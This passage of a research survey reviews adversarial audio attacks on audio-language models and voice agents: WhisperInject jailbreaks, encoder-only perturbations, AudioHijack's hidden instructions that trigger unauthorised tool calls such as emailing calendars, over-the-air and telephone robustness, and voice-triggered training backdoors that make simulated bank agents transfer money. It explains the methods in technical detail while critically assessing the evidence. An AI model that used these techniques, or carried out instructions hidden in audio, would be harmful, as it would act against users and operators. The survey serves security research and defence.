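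| Model | AdvBench, StrongREJECT | AdvBench, LlamaGuard | JailbreakBench, StrongREJECT | JailbreakBench, LlamaGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | 87.0% | 91.3% | 61.0% | 84.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 78.3% | 100% | 55.0% | 81.0% |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 69.6% | 78.3% | 34.0% | 73.0% |
| Gemma 3n 4B | 60.9% | 65.2% | 48.0% | 63.0% |
| Gemma 3n 2B | 56.5% | 69.6% | 34.0% | 73.0% |

The average on JailbreakBench depends heavily on the evaluator, at 46% with StrongREJECT and 75% with LlamaGuard. For Phi-4-Multimodal, the first stage found an answer scoring 9 or more for only 40% of these requests, yet LlamaGuard classified 73% of the final answers as unsafe. Many of those answers were probably milder than the ones the attack was designed to find. The AdvBench figures are also imprecise, because each request accounts for more than four percentage points.

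The attack is probably not hard to hear. Dingeto and colleagues let each sample change by up to 0.2, on a scale where the loudest possible sample is 1, and the largest changes they measured reached this limit. Even when the speech is as loud as the format allows, a change of that size is −14 dB by Carlini and Wagner's measure, or about seven times the amplitude of the average change in Carlini and Wagner's attack. The altered audio scored 0.70 on a computed estimate of intelligibility, where clean speech would score 1.

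In the test, six people listened through headphones and said whether the audio sounded like "How's the weather today?" All of them said yes every time, which shows that they still recognised the harmless question and that the harmful content was not audible as words. But the question gave them the sentence in advance, and nobody asked whether they heard noise. Recognition was still 100% when Dingeto and colleagues raised the limit to 0.5, so the test would not have revealed even a very loud disturbance.

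Raising the limit did not make the attack more successful either. On Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, the StrongREJECT rate was 87% at a limit of 0.2, 65% at 0.3 and 83% at 0.5. The higher limits allow every change that the lowest one does, so the drop must reflect how well each search happened to go.

The paper opens with a viral video that makes smart devices misbehave, but its experiments produced only text. A user who asked about the weather and heard instructions for a crime would notice at once. The method would be more useful to an attacker if it triggered a silent tool call, but Dingeto and colleagues did not test this.

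### Attacking only the encoder

An attacker needs the whole model's parameters to make AdvWave's altered sounds or to use WhisperInject. Companies often keep their language model secret but build it on a published audio encoder, such as OpenAI's Whisper. Ziv, Lapid and Sipper (2025), in *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder*, showed that the encoder's parameters can be enough for an attack.

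The researchers had a speech synthesiser say a command such as "Unlock the door" and recorded the vectors that the encoder produced. They then searched for a change that, when applied to other recordings, would make the encoder produce similar vectors. They compared the vectors by cosine similarity, as speaker verification does, but separately for each short stretch of sound. If the vectors match closely enough, the language model cannot distinguish the altered recording from one in which somebody really gives the command. Leaving the language model out of the calculation halved the memory required and made each step 3.7 times as fast.

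The change is universal, meaning that the attacker computes it once for each command and can then add it to recordings not used in the calculation. Ziv and colleagues computed three such changes on one collection of read speech and added each to 1,000 recordings from each of three other sets, with different speakers and accents. Against Qwen2-Audio, the average success rate was 92.6% for "Unlock the door", 91.5% for "I will delete your data" and 72.8% for the wake phrase "Hey Qwen". Random noise with the same amplitude limit never succeeded, which fits the earlier arithmetic about changes that cancel out.

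The limit on the change was 0.02, a tenth of the limit in WhisperInject. Ziv and colleagues call the change imperceptible based on this limit and a visual comparison of the sounds' frequencies, but they report no listening test. Schönherr and colleagues' second test showed that people may notice a change even when they cannot make out the command.

An attempt counted as successful if the model's transcription matched the command exactly, apart from capitals, punctuation and, for the wake phrase, common misspellings. This is strong evidence that the attacker controlled which words the model recognised, but the model was not connected to anything it could operate, so the test did not show whether a voice agent would carry out the command. Ziv and colleagues also tested only one model, and its language model is public. Whether the attack would work on a closed product depends on how far its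 developer has retrained the encoder, because a change to the sound computed using the published encoder may not work on a retrained one.

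## Hijacking an agent through a recording its user plays

A user who asks a voice agent to summarise a voicemail or identify a song gives it audio that someone else made. An attacker can alter that recording to take over the agent, but must compute the change without knowing what the user will ask. Chen and colleagues designed the AudioHijack attack for this situation and presented it at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in May 2026.

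They call it the first systematic study of the attack and name only one predecessor, the 2023 work by Bagdasaryan and colleagues. That work targeted LLaVA and PandaGPT, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *Indirect Instruction Injection in Multi-Modal LLMs* (2023). The claim to be first may be slightly too strong, because *Evaluating Robustness of Large Audio Language Models to Audio Injection*, by Hou, He and colleagues, had already tested five models in four scenarios of malicious audio injection.

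### Making the model write the instruction

The simplest way to plant an instruction is to mix a spoken command into the recording, but the user would probably hear it, and some models don't follow spoken instructions. An attacker could also alter the sound until the model's vectors for it resemble those of a typed command. Chen and colleagues say this often fails because models represent sound and text too differently. Ziv and colleagues avoided this problem in their attack on the encoder by imitating the vectors of a spoken command.

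AudioHijack instead optimises the audio to make the model produce a target response, as in the general formula for adversarial audio. The target can be a tool call or a sentence that announces an action, after which the model may write the matching tool call as though the user had asked for it.

The attack also worked on Qwen-Audio and Gemma 3n, which can analyse recordings but don't support voice chat, so it doesn't require a model that follows spoken instructions. Training a model to ignore commands spoken in a recording would therefore probably not be enough to stop it.

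### Getting a gradient through the codebook

Rounding to discrete tokens blocks the gradient. AdvWave handled this by splitting the calculation into two steps. Chen and colleagues use a single step, replacing the hard choice of the nearest codebook entry with a soft one when they compute the gradient.

The soft choice gives every codebook entry a weight, with larger weights for nearer entries. In the earlier codebook, entry 1 is at (1, 0) and entry 2 is at (0, 1). A stretch of sound at (0.9, 0.2) is 0.22 away from entry 1 and 1.20 away from entry 2. Applying the attention formula to the negative distances gives weights of 0.73 and 0.27. If the attacker moves the sound to (0.88, 0.22), it still becomes token 1, but the first weight falls to 0.72, so the attacker can tell which way the change is pushing the sound.

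The actual method also adds randomness to the weights, which this example leaves out. During the calculation, the model still receives the nearest entry, as it would in normal use. Only the gradient is approximate, so the attacker can see at each step whether the real output is getting closer to the target.

### Competing with a request the attacker cannot see

An audio change computed for one request, such as "Transcribe this", may fail when the user asks who is speaking. Chen and colleagues found that the model attended more to the altered audio in successful attacks than in failed ones, where the user's words drew its attention away.

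They responded in two ways. The first was to compute the change with 100 different requests, so that it could not depend on any one of them. The second was to add a term to the loss that penalises the recording for getting too little attention:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{att}}=\max\{\kappa-W,\;0\}$$

Here $W$ is the total attention weight on the audio tokens while the model produces the target response, averaged over all sets of weights in all layers. The attacker chooses the minimum, $\kappa$. If $\kappa$ were 0.30 and $W$ were 0.22, the term would add 0.08 to the loss. Once $W$ reaches 0.30, the term is zero.

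Using many different requests to compute a recording contributed most to the attack's success. In a test on Voxtral-Mini, recordings computed for a single request succeeded in 18–65% of trials with new requests, depending on the misbehaviour, while those computed for many requests succeeded in more than 77%. The attention term added 11 to 33 percentage points to the success rate of single-request recordings, but only 1 to 14 to that of many-request recordings. Even without the term, attention to the altered audio rose during the calculation, so some of the shift seems to be a by-product of any successful attack. A defender can look for this shift, though an attacker who knows that can reduce it.

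An attacker doesn't need many sample requests either. The success rate on Voxtral-Mini stayed above 64% with 20 sample requests and above 85% with 50.

### Disguising the change as an echo

To control an agent's response exactly, whatever the user asks, an attacker usually has to make a larger change to the recording, which is easier to hear. Adding the change directly to the recording tends to sound like electronic noise. AudioHijack makes the change resemble reverberation, the echoes that a room adds to a sound.

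A room's impulse response is the pattern of its echoes, which engineers can obtain by recording a very short sound, such as a clap, in the room. They can then apply the pattern to any other recording by convolution, which adds delayed and scaled copies of the recording to itself. For instance, the pattern (1, 0, 0.3) follows a click of height 1 with an echo of height 0.3 two samples later.

AudioHijack starts with the impulse response of a real room. It divides the recording into pieces about a fifth of a second long and adjusts the impulse response separately for each one, then smooths the joins and restores the original loudness. The change consists of echoes of the recording, so it fades when the recording does, whereas added noise can still be heard in a pause. But the echo in a real room doesn't change five times a second, so the result only approximates natural reverberation.

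The full objective combines the three requirements:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}}=\mathbb{E}_{c}\big[L(M(\hat{x},c),\,r)\big]+\alpha\,\lVert\hat{x}-x*\delta_0\rVert_2+\beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{att}}$$

- The first term is the average loss over the sample requests $c$. It falls as the model $M$, given the altered recording $\hat{x}$, becomes more likely to produce the target response $r$.
- The second term measures how far $\hat{x}$ is from $x*\delta_0$, the original recording with the real room's echo applied. It keeps the change close to natural reverberation.
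- The third term is the attention penalty described above.

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ weight the second and third terms. A larger $\alpha$ makes the recording sound more like one made in a real room, but leaves less freedom to control the model.

### Results on thirteen models

Chen and colleagues tested 13 open models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. In the tests without tools, they tried to induce five kinds of misbehaviour:

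- Auditory blindness, in which the model claims that the recording is empty or that it can't process audio.
- Prompt refusal, in which it declines a harmless request.
- Disinformation, such as a claim that scientists have proved the Earth is flat.
- Phishing delivery, in which it gives the user the attacker's link.
- Persona control, in which it starts talking like a pirate or a cat.

The researchers chose two target responses for each misbehaviour and tested the altered audio for each response with 100 requests that were not used to calculate it. With ten responses and 13 models, this made 13,000 trials. Three language models judged whether the answers showed the intended misbehaviour.

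Averaged over the models, the attack succeeded in 84–94% of trials, depending on the misbehaviour. The exact target wording appeared slightly more often, in 89–95% of trials. Part of the difference came from the disinformation trials, because VITA-Audio and Llama-Omni sometimes stated the falsehood and then corrected it.

The number of trials makes the evidence look larger than it is, because there were only 130 combinations of model and target response, and all 100 trials of each combination used the same altered audio. The new requests came from the same two public collections as those used in the calculation, so they were not very different in kind. Success varied little with request length, although it fell slightly for spoken requests of more than 100 tokens.

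SpeechGPT was the exception, with attack success rates of 15–42%. Chen and colleagues attribute this to its codebook, which has only 1,000 entries, compared with more than 16,300 in the other two models that rely on discrete tokens. A smaller codebook gives the attacker fewer ways to steer the model. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on one old model, and AdvWave succeeded against SpeechGPT 60% of the time on a different task by adding an audible noise after the request. A coarse codebook also discards detail that the model may need to understand speech.

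As with WhisperInject, the user would notice most of these responses at once, so the disguise is more useful when the agent acts without saying much.

### Unauthorised tool calls

Three of the models can use tools. Chen and colleagues gave them functions for searching the web, downloading a file, listing calendar events and sending an email. An attack counted as successful only if the model made a correctly written call to the right function with the right details.

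The table shows the success rates. In some tests the target response was the tool call itself, and in others it was a sentence announcing the action, after which the model still had to make the call.

| Unauthorised action | Target response | Ultravox-v5 | Phi-4-Multimodal | Voxtral-Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search the web | Tool call | 99% | 92% | 96% |
| Search the web | Sentence | 100% | 91% | 91% |
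| Download a file | Tool call | 100% | 83% | 95% |
| Download a file | Sentence | 86% | 78% | 89% |
| List the calendar, then email it | Sentence | 95% | 83% | 59% |

The paper's headline range of 79–96% matches this table rather than the 13-model test. Averaged over the three models, the rows range from 79% for emailing the calendar to 96% for a web search with the tool call as the target.

Emailing the calendar takes two tool calls. The attacker can't write the second in advance because it contains the events returned by the first, so the model has to fill them in. Voxtral-Mini often asked the user for confirmation before sending the email, which cut the attack's success rate to 59%. Chen and colleagues call this modest resistance. The question is also a warning to the user, who had asked only about a recording. But the software didn't require confirmation, and in most trials the model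 sent the email without asking.

Chen and colleagues defined the agent's tools themselves, so they knew what it could do and what each function was called. A real attacker, targeting a bank's agent for example, may have to find this out or guess. The results for sentences suggest that an attacker may not need the exact names, since the model can supply them, but the researchers did not test the attack on an agent with unknown tools.

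### Longer recordings

The recordings in the main tests were 15 seconds long. With shorter recordings, the attack on Voxtral-Mini succeeded at least 63% of the time at 7.5 seconds and at least 75% at 10 seconds.

When an attacker alters only part of a long recording, the rest also influences the model's response. Chen and colleagues altered 15 seconds of clips lasting 1 to 10 minutes to try to make Gemma 3n respond that it could hear nothing.

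| Length of clip | Success | Time to compute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 min | 97% | 32 min |
| 3 min | 85% | 61 min |
| 5 min | 76% | 80 min |
| 7 min | 73% | 93 min |
| 9 min | 63% | 103 min |
| 10 min | 58% | 107 min |

Altering 30 seconds of the 10-minute clip instead of 15, or 5% of its length, raised success from 58% to 89%. A longer clip therefore makes the attack harder but doesn't rule it out. Computing the attack on the 10-minute clip took almost all the memory of two professional graphics cards, and the researchers could not test anything longer. They ran this test only on the smallest of their models, with one of the least harmful misbehaviours. Attacks that trigger tool calls may be less successful on long clips, because they were among the most sensitive to shrinking the altered section.

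Randomness in the model's word choice also affected tool calls more than most other misbehaviours. Raising it well above the normal setting made the model more likely to garble a call, though the success rate on Voxtral-Mini stayed above 60%.

### Models hosted by Microsoft and Mistral

Chen and colleagues made their recordings using open models, then sent them to three related models that companies offer as online services without giving users the parameters. One was from Microsoft and two were from the French company Mistral.

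| Misbehaviour | Microsoft Phi-4-Multimodal | Mistral Voxtral Mini | Mistral Voxtral Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditory blindness | 88% | 97% | 57% |
| Prompt refusal | 98% | 93% | 65% |
| Disinformation | 83% | 55% | 37% |
| Phishing delivery | 67% | 52% | 14% |
| Persona control | 53% | 71% | 55% |
| Tool misuse | 58% | 65% | 41% |

These rates are higher than an attacker should expect from a new recording, because for each misbehaviour the researchers used 50 attempts that had already succeeded on the open model. For tool misuse, Voxtral-Mini's average was 86% in the local tests and 65% on the hosted version. If the attempts that failed locally would also have failed online, the overall rate would be about 56%. With 50 attempts, a measured rate of 50% is also compatible with a true rate from about 36% to 64%.

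The first two columns show that an attack made on an open model can work on the hosted model of the same name, even when the service uses an unknown format for its tools. The third column is a harder test of transfer because Voxtral Small has the same audio encoder as Voxtral Mini but a different language model, with 24 billion parameters. All six rates were lower there, by 16 to 40 percentage points. The phishing rate fell to 14%, probably because a link is useless unless every character is right.

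In a review published with the paper, the conference's programme committee credited the attack with "strong cross-model transferability". Chen and colleagues themselves call generalisation across models insufficient, especially between model families. The hosted results support their more cautious view, since all three targets had a closely related model with public parameters. These results provide little evidence about GPT-Live-1 or Gemini 4 Live.

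Chen and colleagues reported the vulnerability to Microsoft and Mistral. In AI Nexus Daily's *Voice AI Systems Are Vulnerable to Hidden Audio Attacks* (2026), a copy of an IEEE Spectrum report, a Microsoft spokesperson said that the study had tested "controlled, direct interactions with the model itself", and that this helps Microsoft make its models more resilient. The spokesperson added that models often run inside larger applications, and that Microsoft offers developers tools and guidance for adding further protections. Mistral had not replied when the report came out.

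Microsoft describes the test fairly. The researchers used the companies' programming interfaces with tools they defined themselves, and they acknowledge that they did not examine complete products or devices. But Microsoft does not dispute in its reply that the model produced the calls. It also leaves the extra protection to developers, and an application that runs every call the model produces would lack that protection.

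### How imperceptible the change is

Chen and colleagues describe the altered audio as "highly imperceptible", but their evidence comes from computed measures. The preprint states that no human subjects took part in any experiment. The conference version omits that sentence.

The researchers compared their echo method with two ways of adding a change directly. One capped the change to each sample, as $\epsilon$ does in the general formula, and the other penalised the change's overall size. They used five models and 15 recordings, five each of speech, music and other sounds. PESQ is a computed estimate of how listeners would rate speech quality, from about 1 (bad) to about 4.5 (excellent).

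| Method | SNR, speech | SNR, other sounds | SNR, music | PESQ, speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added change, capped per sample | 9.9 dB | 12.8 dB | 14.7 dB | 1.18 |
| Added change, penalised by size | 22.2 dB | 25.3 dB | 27.2 dB | 2.23 |
| Echo | 29.3 dB | 28.6 dB | 30.1 dB | 3.16 |

The echo method has the best scores throughout, but the comparison favours it. The researchers compared the other two methods' output with the original recording, but they compared the echo method's output with a copy of the original that already had the room's echo, so the echo itself did not count as distortion. If the echo had a tenth of the recording's power, the altered recording would score only about 10 dB against the untouched original, but could score 29 dB against the copy with the echo.

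Chen and colleagues chose the copy as the fairer reference, and there is a case for it, since users rarely have the original for comparison and many genuine recordings contain some echo. If the aim is to pass as a recording made in an ordinary room, it makes sense to measure the distance from such a recording. But that distance can't show that people would hear no difference from the original.

Even when compared with the copy containing the echo, speech averaged 3.16 on PESQ. PESQ approximates a five-point scale on which 3 is "fair" and 4 is "good", so this score suggests an audible loss of quality beyond the echo. Music may hide the change better, because it usually contains reverberation already, and it had the highest signal-to-noise ratio of the three.

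A listening test could have settled the question. Schönherr and colleagues ran two such tests of their attack on a speech recogniser and found that people missed the hidden text but could tell that the altered recordings sounded worse. AudioHijack might well do better, since listeners are more used to echo than to noise. On the present evidence, "inconspicuous" is a safer description than "imperceptible".

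### What the press reported

A web page about the paper by Chen and colleagues lists six outlets that picked up the story after IEEE Spectrum. Much of the coverage made the attack sound harder to hear than the evidence supports. Futurism called the audio "completely undetectable to the human ear", and Infobae also wrote that people cannot detect the signals. CyberInsider's *AI assistants can be hijacked and manipulated by inaudible sounds* uses the more careful "nearly imperceptible" in its text. An account quoted in FeedBagel's *Hidden audio signals can hijack AI voice assistants into performing unauthorized actions* comes closest to what the method does. It describes a hypothetical video call that sounds normal except for "a little more of an echo than usual". AudioHijack changes sound that people can hear, so "inaudible" would better suit an ultrasonic attack.

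Some coverage misstated the results. Piacente, in *Los sistemas de voz de IA son vulnerables a ataques de audio*, reported that the attack succeeded 79–96% of the time without being noticed, but Chen and colleagues measured only what the models did, not whether anyone noticed. The IEEE Spectrum report counted the commercial services among the 13 open models, although the researchers tested them separately and found lower success rates for most misbehaviours. Infobae wrote that attacks carry over easily from open to commercial systems, yet phishing succeeded only 14% of the time on Voxtral Small.

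Futurism also imagined a background video hijacking a smart speaker or phone and reaching the owner's photos and bank accounts. The OECD's *Researchers Demonstrate Inaudible Audio Attacks That Hijack AI Voice Assistants* (2026), an AI-generated summary in the organisation's incident monitor, says the attack can hijack smart speakers. The experiments involved neither smart speakers nor bank accounts. In the closest test, a model listed calendar events and emailed them to an address the researchers chose.

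Chen told IEEE Spectrum that computing the signal takes half an hour. This matches the 32 minutes needed for a one-minute clip on the smallest model, but a 10-minute clip took more than three times as long, and many podcasts are longer than that. He also said his team had injected altered audio into a live voice chat in real time, in work that was still unpublished.

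## What hidden-audio attacks need outside the laboratory

In the published AudioHijack tests, the attackers had the parameters of the target model or a closely related one, and the altered recording reached the model as an intact file. Attackers outside the laboratory may have neither advantage. Against a closed model, they have to rely on attacks that transfer from another model or on trial and error. Sound played in a room or over the telephone also changes before it reaches the model. A malicious supplier can avoid both problems by tampering with the model before anyone installs it.

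### Access to the parameters

According to Chen and colleagues, many companies, including Ultravox, Microsoft and Mistral, publish the models behind their voice services or close variants of them. AudioHijack's tests on hosted models depended on such releases.

Operators usually add private instructions to an open model, and an attack computed without them might fail. In *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World*, Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues (2026) tested this on Qwen2-Audio with a noise that made the model write "Hey Qwen". They replaced the standard instruction with one that described a voice assistant and told it to ignore background noise. The noise still worked every time. Keeping the instructions secret seems to give an open model little protection, at least when the target output is this short.

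There is little evidence on whether these attacks transfer to unrelated closed models, and most of it is negative. AdvWave's recordings, made on SpeechGPT, did poorly against GPT-4o. Sadasivan and colleagues leave the question to future work, and Carlini and Wagner listed it as open for speech recognisers in 2018. None of the studies described so far shows a hidden instruction, computed on an open model, controlling a closed model from another family. But there are too few published tests to conclude that GPT-Live-1 or Gemini 4 Live would resist such an instruction.

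### Background sounds found by trial and error

An attacker without access to a model's parameters can still send it many recordings and learn from its answers. Zhang and Lin (2025) did this in *ERIS* with everyday sounds such as rain, birdsong and ticking clocks. They mixed each spoken harmful request with sounds from a set of 33 and had GPT-4o score the target model's answers from 1 (harmless) to 5 (extremely harmful). The program then blended the highest-scoring mixtures in pairs, sometimes added a new sound, and repeated the process.

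Across 100 harmful requests, the attack's success rate was 91% against Qwen2-Audio, 94% against DiVA, 95% against MiniCPM-o and 100% against Qwen-Audio. The average was 95%, compared with 51% for Best-of-N. This comparison is hard to judge because Zhang and Lin don't report how many tries either method used. They also give no success rate for the plain requests, so it is unclear how much the background sounds added.

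"Real-world" in the method's full name describes the kind of sound used, not how it reached the model. The researchers mixed the sounds digitally and do not report playing them through a loudspeaker. The harmful request is also spoken in plain words, over background sound that starts out roughly as loud as the speech. A bystander might find the noise unremarkable but would still hear the request. The attack is therefore better suited to a caller who wants to jailbreak the model than to a third party who has to hide an instruction from the user.

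### From a loudspeaker to a microphone

A room adds echoes, and even one that arrives almost immediately can spoil a computed change. Suppose the change alternates between +1 and −1 at 16,000 samples a second, and an echo half as strong arrives one sample later. Each +1 combines with an echo of −0.5, so half the change disappears. If the echo arrives two samples later, it strengthens the change to 1.5 instead. Sound travels about 2 centimetres in the time of one sample, so moving the phone slightly can turn one case into the other. The lower frequencies that carry most of a voice change much more slowly, so people can understand speech in rooms where a computed change fails.

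Carlini and Wagner's recordings did not survive playback, but they expected that later ones would. Yakura and Sakuma (2018), in *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack*, soon managed it against a speech recogniser by simulating playback and recording while they computed the change. In the notation used earlier, the attacker solves

$$\min_{\delta}\;\mathbb{E}_{A}\big[L\big(f(A(x+\delta)),\,y\big)\big],$$

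where $A$ is a randomly chosen distortion, such as an echo or added noise. Averaging over many distortions favours changes that work under most of them, much as AudioHijack averages over many possible user requests.

*CommanderSong* (2018) reports that in ordinary homes and offices, background noise caused less trouble than the loudspeaker's electronic noise and distortion in the receiving device. The researchers allowed for these effects when calculating the attack audio, but warn that it may work only with the devices they measured. *Adversarial Music* (2019) describes an attack, disguised as music, on an easier target, the small program that listens for an assistant's name. *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples* (2023) cites an attack on speech recognition that worked from up to 6 metres away, even without a line of sight.

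Sadasivan and colleagues applied the method to Qwen2-Audio, an audio-language model. They computed a four-second noise, played it through the loudspeaker of an HP Chromebook and recorded it with an iPhone 15. They then gave the model the recording and checked whether its answer contained the target phrase. The table shows how success depended on the distortions they had simulated.

| Distortions simulated in the calculation | Success after playback |
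|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Shifts in time | 0% |
| Shifts in time, added noise | 0% |
| Shifts in time, missing frequency bands | 70% |
| All three | 100% |

Without over-the-air playback, the attack succeeded every time, including with "Hey Qwen, send money to X" as the target. Playing the audio over the air therefore caused the failure in the first row, and the last row shows that an attacker can prepare for this.

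The experiment was small, however. Each percentage comes from ten answers, and the paper does not mention repeated playbacks, different rooms, the playback volume or the distance between the laptop and the phone. The researchers limited the noise's amplitude in the file, but its loudness in the room depends on the volume setting, and they did not test whether people noticed it. The only target they name in their follow-up tests of the played noise is "Hey Qwen", and Qwen2-Audio merely wrote the phrase. They acknowledge that a real assistant may have a separate wake-word detector and ask for a password before sending money.

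The user was also silent during the attack, so the noise had no spoken request to compete with. AudioHijack's audio did have to compete with spoken requests, but in the published tests it did not have to work when played aloud in a room. An attack on someone talking to a voice assistant would have to work under both conditions.

Many phones and meeting programs also suppress noise, and they may remove an attack's computed noise too. Sadasivan and colleagues ran the iPhone recording through noise-reduction software. At full strength it stopped the attack, but at 75% strength or less the attack still succeeded every time. The recording also failed after every change of sample rate they tried, the smallest of which was 20%. The original file still worked in 70% of trials after full noise reduction and in all trials after the 20% changes. Playback seems to have made the attack much less able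 to withstand further processing. An attacker who expected this processing could simulate it too, as the researchers did with shifts in time.

Disrupting an assistant takes less precision than commanding it. In a second attack, Sadasivan and colleagues computed a noise that pushed the audio encoder's vectors away from their normal values, without aiming for any particular answer. They played it alongside 25 clips of speech and had the model transcribe each recording four times. The model's perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens it was choosing among, averaged 14, compared with 3 for random noise and 1 for clean speech. In one transcript, "Peter, crouching in the front seat, saw nothing" became "Peter, look at the front of this dino." Such noise could make an agent useless in a shop or a car, but it would not give the attacker control.

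### Through a telephone line

A traditional telephone call carries frequencies from about 300 to 3,400 hertz. The network takes 8,000 samples a second, and digital audio can represent frequencies only up to half its sampling rate. Sadasivan and colleagues computed their noise at 16,000 samples a second, which allows frequencies up to 8,000 hertz. A traditional call would carry less than 40% of that range and would lose any part of the attack outside it. Newer high-definition calls carry frequencies up to about 7,000 hertz.

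Ultrasound lies far above either limit, so a caller cannot send it down the line. An attacker near someone else's phone could still use it, because that phone's microphone would turn the ultrasound into an audible command before the line carried it. The person at the other end would hear the command.

Next, a codec compresses the sound. A typical landline codec rounds each sample to one of 256 levels. About 50 times a second, many mobile codecs send a short description of a filter that imitates the vocal tract and of the signal that drives it, instead of the waveform itself. The receiving end rebuilds the speech from these descriptions. The result sounds like the caller, but the fine detail of the waveform, which adversarial audio often depends on, differs from the original.

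None of the studies described so far tested optimised audio over a real telephone call. The closest evidence comes from Sadasivan and colleagues, who passed their noise through EnCodec, a neural-network codec that is not a telephone standard, at five levels of compression. The iPhone recording failed at all five levels, and the original file succeeded only at the lightest, in half of the trials. However, they had not optimised the noise to survive a codec. Telephone codecs are published standards, so an attacker could simulate them while optimising the noise, just as earlier researchers simulated rooms. A codec's rounding interrupts the gradient, but AudioHijack worked around the same problem in models that round sound to tokens.

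Until someone runs that test, the telephone is best regarded as a serious obstacle to hidden-audio attacks, though how difficult it is to overcome is unknown. It does not protect an agent against attacks that use ordinary speech, such as persuasion or story framing, because telephone networks are designed to keep speech intelligible.

### Triggers planted during training

A supplier who tampers with the model doesn't need access to the sound on the day of the attack. Suppose a speech model trains on 1,000 recordings, only 30 of them in an angry voice, and the supplier replaces the correct answers for those 30 with a harmful one. Training makes all 1,000 answers more likely. Giving the harmful answer only to angry voices fits the whole set, so the model tends to learn that rule.

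*Hidden in the Noise* (2025) tested several such backdoor triggers on audio-language models. Those based on noise worked 88.7% of the time on average, even though only a small share of the training examples had been altered, and they had little effect on normal use. The paper is one of two that Feng and colleagues cite on emotion and accent as triggers. An attacker can imitate an emotion during a call. An accent is a cruder trigger because every customer who has it would set off the backdoor, making discovery more likely.

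Other researchers have used sounds that contain no speech. *Hidden in Plain Sound* (2024) used environmental noises to make the speech recogniser Whisper output false phrases, and found that software that passes on only speech could filter out the noises. *Modulation-Based Backdoors* (2026) planted triggers in speaker recognition and reported high success rates in digital and physical tests.

Filtering out everything but speech doesn't help if the trigger is the victim's own voice. Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026), in *You Are the Trigger*, trained speech models to behave normally until one particular person spoke, which activated a backdoor. The attacker has to control a stage of the model's training and have some recordings of the victim, for example from interviews.

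The training has two phases. In the first, the model learns to tell speakers apart, which makes identity information easier to use. In the second, it trains on the victim's speech with altered transcripts and other people's speech with normal ones. The main experiment used the actor Judi Dench as the victim, with two minutes of real speech and 18 minutes of cloned speech. The researchers measured success only on real recordings from other sessions.

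They first trained the models to replace whatever the victim said with "I am hacked". Whisper-medium did so for 90.2% of Dench's recordings and 1.7% of other people's. For Parakeet, a speech recogniser from Nvidia, the rates were 97.0% and 0%. But Dench was the easiest target. For four other actors, Whisper-medium's rate ranged from 49.9% to 67.7%, which is a better guide to what an attacker could expect with a new victim.

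In a second experiment, the models kept the victim's words but added an instruction to transfer $5,000. Krčo and colleagues passed the altered transcripts to language-model agents that could make transfers in a simulated bank. The last four columns show how often each agent made the transfer.

| Speech model | Added for Dench | Added for others | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet | Claude Haiku | Claude Opus |
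|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper-medium | 93.2% | 1.7% | 57.3% | 70.8% | 47.9% | 82.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B | 77.4% | 3.3% | 94.8% | 70.8% | 48.9% | 76.0% |

Multiplying the success rates of the two stages gives a chance of about 38% to 77% that one recording of Dench leads to a transfer. The paper's abstract has slightly different figures, with the instruction added to 96.9% of transcripts and carried out in up to 87.5% of cases.

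The uncompromised agents in this experiment received the instruction as part of the user's own message, and nothing in the text showed that the user had never said it. A cascaded system is therefore also exposed if someone has tampered with its speech recogniser, even though its language model never receives the sound. Comparing the transcript with the recording would reveal the extra sentence, but an operator who keeps only transcripts could not do this. The simulated bank also made the transfer without asking the user to confirm it, whereas Starling's app requires a tap on the screen.

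A telephone line might weaken the backdoor. When Krčo and colleagues limited Dench's recordings to the telephone band, Whisper-medium's average success rate with "I am hacked" fell from 90.2% to 53.2%. They trained the model three times, and the reported spread of 49 points implies that the backdoor almost never worked in one version and worked on about 96% or more of recordings in another. A malicious supplier could train several versions and distribute one that still works on telephone-band audio. The test only limited the frequency range, so it does not show how a real call's codec would affect the backdoor. Moderate noise and echo weakened the backdoor less, with average success rates of 81.4% and 83.5%.

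Tampering can also make a model noticeably less accurate. On FLEURS, a public speech collection not used in training, Whisper-medium's share of wrong words rose from 6.7% to 13.2%. The two Qwen2.5-Omni models wrote "I am hacked" for 26% and 19% of recordings by people who were not the target, often enough that even a brief test would expose the backdoor.

Further training on ordinary recordings removed the backdoor from Whisper-medium almost completely. In tests with two of the other actors, the attack's success rate fell from 55% and 66% to 2% or less, even when the new recordings did not include the target. The training worked less well on Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, where one set of ordinary recordings lowered the average success rate only from about 46% to 32%. The greatest risk is therefore to operators who install a copy of a model from an untrusted source and use it unchanged.

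### Tested attacks and real victims

The table compares what the main attacks need with how researchers delivered them. "File" means that the sound went straight into the model.

| Attack | Access needed | Delivery tested | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues' AudioHijack | Parameters of the target or a close relative | File | 13 open models, three hosted relatives |
| WhisperInject | Parameters | File | Five open models |
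| Ziv and colleagues' encoder attack | Parameters of the audio encoder | File | Qwen2-Audio |
| Sadasivan and colleagues' noise | Parameters | File; laptop loudspeaker to phone microphone | Qwen2-Audio |
| Zhang and Lin's background sounds | The model's answers | File | Four open models |
| DolphinAttack (ultrasound) | A loudspeaker near the device | Through the air | Speech recognisers |
| Krčo and colleagues' voice trigger | Control of a training stage | File, including a simulated telephone band | Whisper, Parakeet, Qwen2.5-Omni |

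None of these studies confirms an attack on a real victim. The tests on commercial services were demonstrations by researchers, and the bank transfers were simulated. Real cases could be hard to recognise, because a transcript may show a strange tool call without showing what in the sound caused it. To investigate one, an operator would need the original audio and the exact version of the model that processed it.

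## Sound filters, guard models and warning prompts

Many operators cannot retrain the model behind their voice agent, but they can process the audio before it reaches the model, have a second model screen it, or add a warning to the system prompt. Most of these measures stop one kind of attack and barely affect another.

### Filtering the sound

The computed changes an attacker makes to a recording are often fragile. Carlini and Wagner, for instance, found that weak random noise could undo theirs. A filter therefore alters every recording slightly before the model receives it, which is meant to destroy the attacker's change while leaving the words intact.

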